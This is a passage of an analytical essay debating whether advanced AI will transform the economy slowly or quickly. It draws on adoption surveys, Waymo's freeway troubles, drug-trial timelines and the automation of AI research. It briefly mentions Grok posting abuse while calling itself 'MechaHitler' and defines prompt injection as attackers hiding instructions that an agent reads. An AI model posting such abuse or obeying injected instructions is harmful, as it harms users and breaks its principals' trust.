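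This is good evidence that reorganisation is slow. It also gives some support to the premise about better models, since a dynamo twice as efficient would have done little for an owner who still had the old belts. But some of those forty years went on working out what an electric factory should look like. Unlike a dynamo, AI far beyond human level could presumably do much of that intellectual work. The rest went on things like rebuilding and retraining, which take time even with a good plan. We can't tell from the forty-year figure how many years each part took.

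Narayanan and Kapoor's modern evidence comes from high-stakes decisions. They had earlier compiled about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and make decisions about them based on those predictions. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Few used more complex methods, and none used transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They conclude that in these areas diffusion lags decades behind innovation, largely because of safety concerns.

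"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates the danger with a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was in effect given the answer. Regulators also slow adoption, sometimes after an accident. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers.

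The AI Futures Project considers these examples outdated. In the 2010s, a hospital had to buy a specialised system, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can now type a question into a chatbot. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, mostly without involving their institutions. Scott Alexander, who is a doctor, thought the number sounded right.

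Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey instead. Most doctors in it used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. "Clinical decision-making" is a broader category than a second opinion, so the two figures may conflict less than they seem to. Doctors still made the decision in both cases. The critics are right that doctors can use general chatbots without going through a hospital's procurement process, but this doesn't show that AI can make clinical decisions without a doctor.

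### Deployment and diffusion

Much of this disagreement is about whether to count deployment or diffusion. A company deploys a capability by making it available in a product, which it can now do for hundreds of millions of people in a day. Diffusion depends on how many of those people use it, for how long and for what. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

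Narayanan and Kapoor are also unconvinced by a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. The chart also stops after two months, before anyone has had time to reorganise their work. A year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users.

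They concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers to become affordable, and many got some practice at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. AI involves no such wait, and in their view this makes adoption feel much faster than it is, because people must keep deciding whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear about it.

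What happened next with thinking models complicates this example, though. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it included a switch that automatically chose the right kind of model. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, this raised the use of thinking models "dramatically", and users did not have to learn anything. The earlier low use, which had looked like a limit on human behaviour, was partly the result of a clumsy menu that a better product fixed almost at once.

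### How far AI had spread by late 2026

In the April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor relied on an August 2024 study, which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it.

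AI use has grown a good deal since then. The polling company Gallup regularly asks US employees how often they use AI in their jobs. The first two rows of figures below come, in order, from *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, both by Gallup's Andy Kemp. The third comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a Gallup page that tracks the results.

| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
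|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

These figures are consistent with more than one forecast. Daily use rose by six percentage points in a year, an increase of 60%. Half of employees will use AI daily in a little under six years if daily use keeps rising by six points a year, or in about two and a half years if it keeps growing by 60% a year. Both periods are far shorter than forty years, but daily use belongs to the early adoption stage, and most of the historical delay came after that stage.

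Reorganisation is much less evident. Among employees whose organisations had adopted AI, 65% told Gallup in May 2026 that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* likewise reports that the benefits are mainly in individual tasks. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort. This looks a lot like early electrification, when factories replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept their old layouts.

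Surveys of firms find lower rates of AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025, compared with about 41% of individuals using generative AI for work. Part of the gap exists because most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also finds that 18% of firms used AI, but the figure rises to 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50% to 60%. Even so, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

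The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. By December 2026, Fortune was reporting a Census figure of about a quarter. Comparisons with earlier years are risky because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) points out, the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in any business function.

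Effects on profits and output are even harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. That figure shows no sharp economic break, though AI may still have had an effect, since productivity depends on many other things.

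This evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how AI has spread so far. It cannot show what would happen after a takeoff, because none had occurred when it was collected.

Patel offers another explanation for the same figures in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), where he argues that people use slow diffusion as an excuse for models that cannot yet do most jobs. His example is a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Someone could train a model for that, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and every job contains hundreds of such tasks. Employers value human workers because they learn such tasks without a special training programme. If Patel is right, firms have been slow to adopt AI because it cannot learn this way, and they might adopt it much faster once it can. Current adoption figures cannot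 distinguish his explanation from Narayanan and Kapoor's, since both predict slow uptake of today's models.

### Who sets the pace

The AI Futures Project first replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. The project points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours in 2025. Its owners briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. The project also cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

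Whether the boldest adopters matter most depends on the effect. National productivity is an average, so a few reckless firms cannot raise it much unless they take customers from the rest. The legal survey also counts a lawyer who tried a chatbot once the same as one who uses it all day, which is the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor complain about.

But hours of use can understate a technology's effect. The critics observe that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, which has still changed retail a great deal. They add that a White House staffer could have got the tariff rates of April 2025 from a chatbot in one sitting. The claim that someone did so is speculation, and the government denied it, but a small amount of use by a powerful person can matter more than a large amount by everyone else.

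Their stronger reply is that a fast takeoff needs very few adopters. In *AI 2027* the most important adopters are the AI companies, the government and the military. The AI companies know the models better than anyone, face little regulation and use new models as soon as they have them. Amodei told Patel that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code. Slow adoption by hospitals and food wholesalers would delay a takeoff inside such a company only indirectly, by limiting on-the-job learning and money.

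The reply is less convincing for government and the military. The critics cite a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the Defense Department signed with four AI companies in mid-2025, earlier than in their scenario. These are signs of interest, but signing a contract comes before even deployment, and civil servants can draft emails with AI without their ministry reorganising its work.

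### Whether better AI would speed up its own adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "diffusion barriers won't be overcome through capability improvement". This is very plausible if the improvement is a slightly better chatbot. After a fast takeoff, firms would have access to AI far more capable than their own staff, and whether the barriers would still hold depends on what they are. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan names four: poor reliability, the work of connecting AI to existing systems, professional knowledge that nobody has written down for the models, and regulation.

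Poor reliability is a fault in the AI system itself. Narayanan's team argued that "70% accurate" can describe an agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks, which a firm can use for those tasks, or one that might fail at any task, which is of little use. They tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. This is valuable evidence that higher scores don't necessarily bring reliability. But no one would call an AI far beyond human level if it failed unpredictably at ordinary work. In their joint statement in Asterisk, both camps include reliability at least equal to that of top humans in the definition of strong AGI. A takeoff that produced strong AGI would therefore remove this barrier, and citing poor reliability against the effects of such a takeoff amounts to assuming that the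 takeoff will not happen.

New employees routinely connect systems and acquire unwritten knowledge. Patel quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled, enterprising immigrants integrate into an economy immediately and that AGI could do whatever they do. Patel thinks this would be easier for AI, because it could read a company's internal messages and documents in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. Employers would also avoid the risk of a bad hire, because they could copy an AI worker they had already vetted.

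The comparison is good, but it proves less than Byrnes suggests. An immigrant usually takes an existing job in a firm that already knows how to manage people. A labour market that easily absorbs one newcomer may not absorb a million at once. And AI that fitted into existing jobs would be like the drop-in replacement that disappointed the factory owners, whose large gains came from reorganising. Still, a supply of cheap, skilled workers that could expand within weeks would change the economy greatly even if no firm reorganised.

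Amodei takes a position between the two. He told Patel that AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies, but "not infinitely fast". A single developer can start using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code straight away, but a large company has to get legal approval, check security, justify the cost and plan the rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers. He expected similar delays with far more powerful AI, which might let a company's revenue grow three- to tenfold a year.

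This supports Narayanan and Kapoor less than it may seem to, because the timescales are very different. Patel put the world's wage bill at more than $50 trillion a year, about 5,000 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Revenue growing tenfold a year would reach that level in under four years, and revenue growing threefold a year in under eight. It won't do so, and Amodei himself said that the curve cannot go on forever. But by this calculation, lawyers, security checks and budget meetings are not enough to turn years into decades, so slow diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense needs stronger barriers.

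Narayanan told Mounk that software engineering, like most cognitive work, is a "sandwich" of deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, with roughly a third of the work in each layer. AI has shortened the building. Even if AI made the building instant and changed nothing else, a project would still take two thirds as long as before. In practice, the deciding and delivering have grown to fill the time saved. Narayanan gives this as the reason AI can write most code without making software engineers obsolete.

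Mounk asked whether this merely reflected the current stage of the technology. This matters because the outer layers could stay human for two reasons. Today's AI may be bad at understanding what customers need and at checking its own work, in which case more capable AI would compress those layers too. Or people may insist that a human answer for the result, however good the AI is, and only this reason would still hold after a takeoff.

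Mounk also suggested that new companies designed around AI could avoid the slow reform of old ones. Such a firm would have no staff to retrain and no old equipment to remove. It would still need licences and customers, and a new clinic would still have to follow a law that requires a doctor's signature. But software and advertising have few such rules, so a new firm there could grow quickly by taking business from its rivals.

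In the keynote, Narayanan says that companies owned and run by AI would be dystopian whether or not the AI shares human values, and that preventing them will take policy, politics and hard work. This changes the argument from a premise that better AI *does not* speed up adoption to a claim that people should not let it. If they fail to prevent it, adoption could be fast.

Anyone who denies that very capable AI could integrate itself must therefore think either that it will lack some ability that consultants and new employees have, or that people will stop it from using its abilities. The first view sets a limit on capability, so it cannot support a claim meant to hold however capable AI becomes. The second sets no such limit and is compatible with a fast takeoff. But it is a prediction about laws and institutions, and the history of the dynamo is little evidence of how well those would hold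 when competitors and foreign governments gain by ignoring them.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to hold both views. In the Asterisk statement they expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AIs. This is a strong forecast about capability. It makes slow effects reasonable to expect, but that expectation then rests largely on the forecast, when the diffusion argument was supposed to support it alone.

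### Whether the economic forecasts survive a takeoff

Some forecasts of modest growth don't rest on doubts about what AI models can do. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* offers an explicit guess that AI will add half a percentage point to yearly economic growth, and its author denies being pessimistic about the models. After thirty years, that extra growth would leave the economy about 16% larger than without it. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with their view that AI would affect jobs slowly. Thompson had cited average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

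Those observations come from an economy without a takeoff. To extend them to a takeoff, we would need a reason to think people will keep finding work that AI cannot do better. The April 2025 essay offers one. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to tasks that nobody has automated yet, including new ones. This has happened many times, but each time the machines could not do the tasks people moved to. In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI would be better than humans at shifting to new tasks as old ones are automated. Strong AGI would therefore remove the mechanism behind the forecast, which helps to explain their concession about strong AGI in the next decade.

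If there were a takeoff, forecasts of slow change in particular sectors would be much more likely to prove right than an economy-wide forecast of half a point. Medicine, law and aviation could change slowly for as long as governments keep the rules that require human judgement there, and physical industry would still have to build its equipment. The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they need robots or rebuilt factories, though it expects AI to help overcome them. The economy-wide forecast would be right only if the slow sectors held back the fast ones, or if people kept the most capable systems out of ordinary work for decades.

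## The argument from real-world feedback and experiments

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument for gradual change is that the need for real-world practice could slow AI capability itself, not just its diffusion. They think that an AI system can learn many useful skills only by practising them in the real world, where practice takes time and mistakes cost money or hurt people. If so, building AI far beyond human ability will take years of practice with real customers, roads and patients, as well as more computers.

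This practice happens in rounds. A developer trains a system, tests it on a small scale, collects data on its mistakes, retrains it and tests it a little more widely. The total time is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each. A system that learns more from each mistake needs fewer rounds, but it has much less effect on their length, which may depend on how fast a patient recovers or how soon a regulator permits a bigger test.

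### Chess in hours, driving in decades

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, started with little more than the rules of a game and improved by playing against itself. After three hours, it was better at chess than any human in history, according to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Every game had a clear result, losses harmed nobody, and the developers could run as many games at once as their computers allowed.

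Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, the driving produced better data, and engineers used the data to improve the software. But this took over two decades, because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

Some invented numbers show how much that limit matters. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 miles of driving, wants to reach 270 million, and needs a year for each round. Getting there takes six years if each round can safely cover ten times the distance of the last, but about eighteen if it can safely cover only twice the distance. AlphaZero's developers, by contrast, could start at full scale on the first day.

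The contrast exaggerates the gap, though. The three hours cover only one training run, not the decades that researchers had already spent on computer chess and neural networks. The two decades of self-driving include all the false starts, the years spent working with much weaker computers, and the invention of methods that nobody will have to invent again. Road testing is slow, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the twenty years it took.

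### Waymo in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo did the calculation itself, excluded freeways, and adjusted the human figures for crashes that people never report. Its cars drive in practically no snow. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that such totals can serve as publicity that plays down odd failures.

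An independent study found much the same on a smaller sample. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human one. Overall, the slow method has worked on the streets where Waymo practised.

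Freeways have been harder. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told reporters in November 2025 that the company had been aiming for them since 2009. He called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo began offering freeway rides that month. It paused them in May 2026 because its cars kept driving into construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

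On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November and that the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the regulator complained that the incidents happened even though Waymo had taken corrective action after similar ones in May. So it took about six months to find a fault, attempt a repair, return to the road and discover that the repair was not good enough.

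Regulators also have to decide whether to judge safety by total accidents or by the crash rate. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. Officials who go by the total will let the fleet grow more slowly.

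This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. It also gives some support to their claim about capability, since a car that enters a closed construction zone has misread the road, and the regulator was only reacting to that error.

### Drug trials and a compressed century

Some knowledge is not in any dataset yet because nobody has done the necessary experiments. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan cites clinical trials, which often require thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Economic policy is in some ways harder to test. To learn how a new tax affects employment, a government has to impose it and wait, and it cannot rerun the same year without the tax for comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor think that societies probably will not, and should not, allow a rapid increase in experiments on people and institutions for the sake of AI development.

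Amodei accepts most of these bottlenecks and still expects enormous change within a decade. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. He writes that it would still be limited by the fixed speed of cells and animals, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. His example of missing data is particle physics, where researchers have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically.

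Even so, Amodei guesses that such AI could give biology its next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Perhaps more than half of the field's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells, and he thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique based on a bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about the system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, and for most of that time they weren't waiting on any experiment. Amodei is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time.

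His forecast requires that researchers spend little time waiting for results that nobody can hurry. Suppose the longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the one before would have taken 100 years. Even with instant thinking, it could fit into ten years only if such waiting made up at most a tenth of the original time. If the trials of a single drug last 10 to 15 years, they use up the whole decade.

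Amodei avoids this problem by expecting much shorter trials, of about a year per drug. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistics support this argument, since the number of patients a trial needs rises roughly with the inverse square of the benefit, so a drug with a tenth of the effect needs about a hundred times as many patients. The COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

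This is plausible for infections, where a trial can show within months that a good vaccine works, but much less plausible for a drug meant to prevent dementia twenty years later. Amodei says that drugs against ageing would need a faster way to test ideas, perhaps through better animal models or simulations. He runs a company that sells AI, and he calls his forecasts guesses, but he is right that a list of bottlenecks does not by itself imply decades of delay. Narayanan and Kapoor would need to show how much of the waiting is unavoidable, and the figure of "10 to 15 years" describes trials of existing drugs.

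### From slow science to slow capability

Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the trials, and no drug designed by AI reaches patients in under ten years. Applications and scientific knowledge would then arrive slowly, but AI capability might not. The system that designed the drug could already be better than every human chemist when the trial starts, and its makers could replace it with something far more capable long before the trial ends.

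In his keynote, Narayanan uses the clinical trials to argue that the bottlenecks to superintelligence are external, so recursive self-improvement would not automatically lead to it. The argument works if "superintelligence" means AI that has already cured cancer, but not if the word has its usual sense, which concerns cognitive ability. Trials delay human scientists just as much, so an AI could outperform every living cancer researcher and still have to wait ten years for its results.

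Narayanan and Kapoor can conclude that capability itself will grow slowly only if they also assume that AI cannot gain the capabilities that matter from computation, simulation or existing data. They accept that this assumption is false for some tasks. For example, language models made translation software relatively trivial to develop, and AlphaZero needed no human games. They have good reasons to make the assumption for other tasks, because employees carry much of an organisation's knowledge in their heads and privacy concerns stop firms from pooling their knowledge. AI may therefore have to learn separately in each sector, or even in each firm.

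But knowing how a firm works is different from being able to learn it. A brilliant graduate doesn't know on the first day how a new employer handles invoices, and nobody takes this as a sign of low ability. An AI that could learn such things as fast as the graduate would be a great advance on today's systems even before it had worked anywhere. So the premise has to cover the ability to learn as well as what AI would learn on the job.

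### Twenty hours at the wheel

The AI Futures Project disputes this premise. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in months, and that some can drive tolerably after ten to twenty hours of practice. If people can do this, nothing about driving itself requires two decades. The project attributes the difference to data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. It treats data efficiency as a quantity to estimate rather than a fixed limit, and complains that Narayanan and Kapoor simply assume AI will not get much better at this.

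Waymo's record supports this in one respect. After hundreds of millions of miles, its cars still drove into a construction zone that a learner driver would probably have recognised, so they evidently lacked something other than more miles of the same kind.

One answer is that the teenager has also had sixteen years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. That is true, but it supports the critics' case at least as much, because almost none of that practice was in driving. The teenager's general experience carried over to a new skill, and the right general training might help AI learn new skills in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that there may be no single breakthrough that makes learning efficient everywhere. They note that language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. This is a fair reason not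 to count on the breakthrough, but only weak evidence that nobody will make it.

A better reply is that learning to drive differs from proving that one drives safely. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) gives Waymo's estimate that human drivers have 2.34 injury crashes per million kilometres, or one in about 265,000 miles. A new driver who covers that distance without one may just be lucky. An average driver has a 5% chance (e⁻³) of covering three times that distance, roughly 800,000 miles, without an injury crash. So it takes about 800,000 miles without one to be reasonably sure, from the record alone, that a driver is better than average. Waymo estimates that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, so even a teenager who learned quickly would need almost a lifetime of driving to pass this test.

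Governments license teenagers without such proof because they know a lot about how people drive, and because one bad driver endangers only the people nearby. A fault in Waymo's software is present in some 4,000 cars at once. But a fleet that size also gathers evidence very quickly. Waymo added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, which works out to 800,000 miles in about a day and a half. Most of the delay comes earlier, while the fleet is still small and the developer has to earn permission to enlarge it. Evidence about rare events also takes longer to gather, and Waymo has still not driven enough to compare fatal crashes on their own.

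The reply is sound, and it gives a lasting reason to expect dangerous applications to arrive slowly. But a driver can be excellent before anyone has proved it, so the data-efficiency objection to the claim about capability still holds.

### What would change Narayanan's mind

Narayanan discussed that claim with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate that Asterisk published in April 2025. Cotra suggested that companies might train AI mostly on games, code, simulations and their own internal work, and that the skills would carry over to messier jobs. She suggested that perhaps ten million rounds of practice on video games would reduce the number of real-world examples an AI lawyer needs from ten million to 10,000. Narayanan agreed that AI could learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing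 rules for each one, but he thought it would often have to learn this inside real organisations, doing real tasks.

He also stressed the harm errors can do. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, more useful than agents that shop online, because a bad paragraph does less damage than a bad purchase. He called slow takeoff "core to my thinking" but did not treat it as certain. He said he expected a long gap between AI being capable and being reliable, but that this was "not logically required".

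Narayanan said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations. So would a real-world skill that a company had developed mostly in the lab, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding would be "super convincing" even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He would also change his views substantially if AI companies began to defer to their own systems across broad areas, letting them lead teams, make procurement decisions and move large sums of money. It would be a "big shift" if a general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, well enough that people would want to use it.

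Cotra described a range of what AI might need, from one brilliant algorithm invented in a basement to billions of data points for every job. She hoped that AI would need the billions of data points, because harms would then appear first in smaller forms, but she thought it plausible that something close to the single algorithm would be enough. She named no single result that would change her mind, but evidence that each new job needs its own large amount of data would count against her view.

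General assistants did arrive within Narayanan's two years. OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on its owner's computer, came out in November 2025. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes how the agent breaks a goal into steps, installs the tools it needs and troubleshoots when something fails. Krebs on Security (2026) reported rapid adoption and a series of security problems. In July 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote about a "Work" mode in ChatGPT that can run code with internet access. By then, Google had also announced its own assistant.

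People wanted to use these systems, which was part of what Narayanan had asked for. But he had also listed barriers such as poor reliability and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In his keynote that month, he still named poor reliability as a barrier and kept his view. His condition was about half met, and he had worded it too loosely for either side to claim a clear win. The freeway ban supports his view more clearly, because it followed from failures that nobody had managed to fix in the lab.

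Progress in software has supported Cotra's view, and it has been faster than she expected. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. This is strong evidence of rapid progress where computers can supply the feedback, but weak evidence that skills transfer to harder areas, because coding was one of the easy areas they were supposed to transfer from.

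### Is AI research one of the slow tasks?

Tasks differ in where feedback comes from and how much harm a mistake does, so the limit on learning affects some far more than others.

| Task | Source of feedback | Cost of a mistake | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules of the game | None | Computing power |
| Writing software | Automatic tests, then users | Usually small before release | Computing power, then users |
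| AI research | Training runs and evaluations | Wasted computing time | Computing power |
| Office work | Colleagues and customers | Money and trust | How fast people respond |
| Driving | Traffic | Injuries and deaths | Permission to expand |
| Medicine | Patients | Injuries and deaths | Biology and regulation |
| Economic policy | Whole economies | Livelihoods | Years until effects appear |

AI research is much closer to chess than to driving, because a failed training run rarely hurts anyone, the company owns all the results, and it can run the next experiment without waiting for customers. Computing power may well be scarce, but that is a separate bottleneck and needs its own argument.

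Cotra feared that companies would aim AI mainly at AI research and leave products like personal assistants until later, when they would be easier to build. Narayanan thought this unlikely, because "much of the learning has to happen through deployment". But AI companies do AI research themselves, so they can deploy a system to their own researchers and collect feedback the same day. Because this kind of deployment is so easy, the need for it gives little reason to expect AI research to speed up slowly.

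Outside feedback still matters for what the research produces. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that we can learn very little from this about its ability to practise law. A company that improves whatever it can measure on its own computers could make very fast progress on exams and much less on the work of a lawyer. It would need lawyers and clients to test whether its AI could do that work, which would slow it down.

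The limit is therefore a good reason to doubt that a takeoff in AI research would immediately produce AI far beyond humans at everything. The resulting AI might start out superhuman at research and coding and still need years of practice in law or medicine. But AI researchers can use computers to work on AI's ability to learn from little experience. If they greatly improved it, the practice might take weeks, and most of the remaining delay in a field like driving would come from proving that the AI was safe.

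## The authors' arguments about AI that improves AI

How soon AI could learn a new job from a little practice depends partly on how fast AI research can go, and therefore on how much of that research AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a few paragraphs of the April 2025 essay that AI-driven research will not bring a sudden leap, and Narayanan argued this again in his July 2026 keynote. These are their most direct arguments against rapid gains in capability. They are fairly easy to test because several groups gave AI systems real research problems in 2026 and graded the results.

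### Herding around famous ideas

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote AI as Normal Technology, the number of new AI papers was doubling in under two years. They doubt that this volume means progress and suggest looking instead at how often new central ideas replace old ones. By that measure, AI has a poor record. For decades, researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's language models. The transformer has dominated for most of the past ten years despite well-known weaknesses.

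The growing number of papers may be part of the cause. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that publishing many new papers in a field tends to entrench its famous ones, because new work then struggles to get read and cited. The papers dated from 1960 to 2014, according to Physics Today's *It's all too much*, and the data supported all six predictions Chu and Evans tested.

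The effect is real but modest. In their *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers every year and compared the ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order had not changed. A tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging did. AI research that doubles every two years grows tenfold in just under seven, so an AI field that behaved like the average one would become more rigid by about that much every seven years. They also acknowledge that they cannot directly rule out another explanation, that fields settle on a canon as they age and happen to grow at the same time.

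Citations are a poor guide to capability, because researchers can keep citing the same famous paper while the systems they build on it improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the length of software tasks the company's models could complete, measured in human working time, rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. Every leading model still used the transformer. The AI Futures Project makes much the same reply, accepting that AI research might one day stagnate through conformity but seeing this as a risk in any field.

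Automation could reduce herding or worsen it. An AI system can read far more papers than a person can, which might help unfashionable ideas get attention, but thousands of copies of one model might all pursue the same ideas. Either way, herding is a reason to doubt that a new kind of AI will soon replace the transformer. It counts against a fast takeoff only if a takeoff needs such a replacement.

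### Automation by degrees

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, but their critics replied that a smooth increase can still be very fast. By Anthropic's figures, its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company added to its main codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. The change took only fifteen months, even though it was too gradual for anyone to name the day on which Anthropic automated its programming.

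It is harder to tell how much this sped up research. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March it polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent guessed that they produced four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes similar statistics published by OpenAI, whose internal use of AI agents, measured by the amount of text they process, grew about 22-fold in six months. OpenAI warns that such numbers do not measure research progress.

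In August 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan made a better argument for slow acceleration in a newsletter post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the parts of a job that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did some share of research work 100 times as fast as people and left the rest unchanged, the unchanged part would limit how much faster research could go overall.

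| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed of research as a whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that even a hundredfold speedup of some parts of research would bring only a small overall gain if many bottlenecks remained. This is true in the upper rows of the table. But if the automated share rose by ten percentage points a year, research would be about nine times as fast after nine years and a hundred times as fast after ten. A gradual rise in automation could therefore end in an abrupt rise in speed. Whether it does depends on what the last tenth of the work consists of and whether AI can learn to do it.

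### What a company might mean by self-improvement

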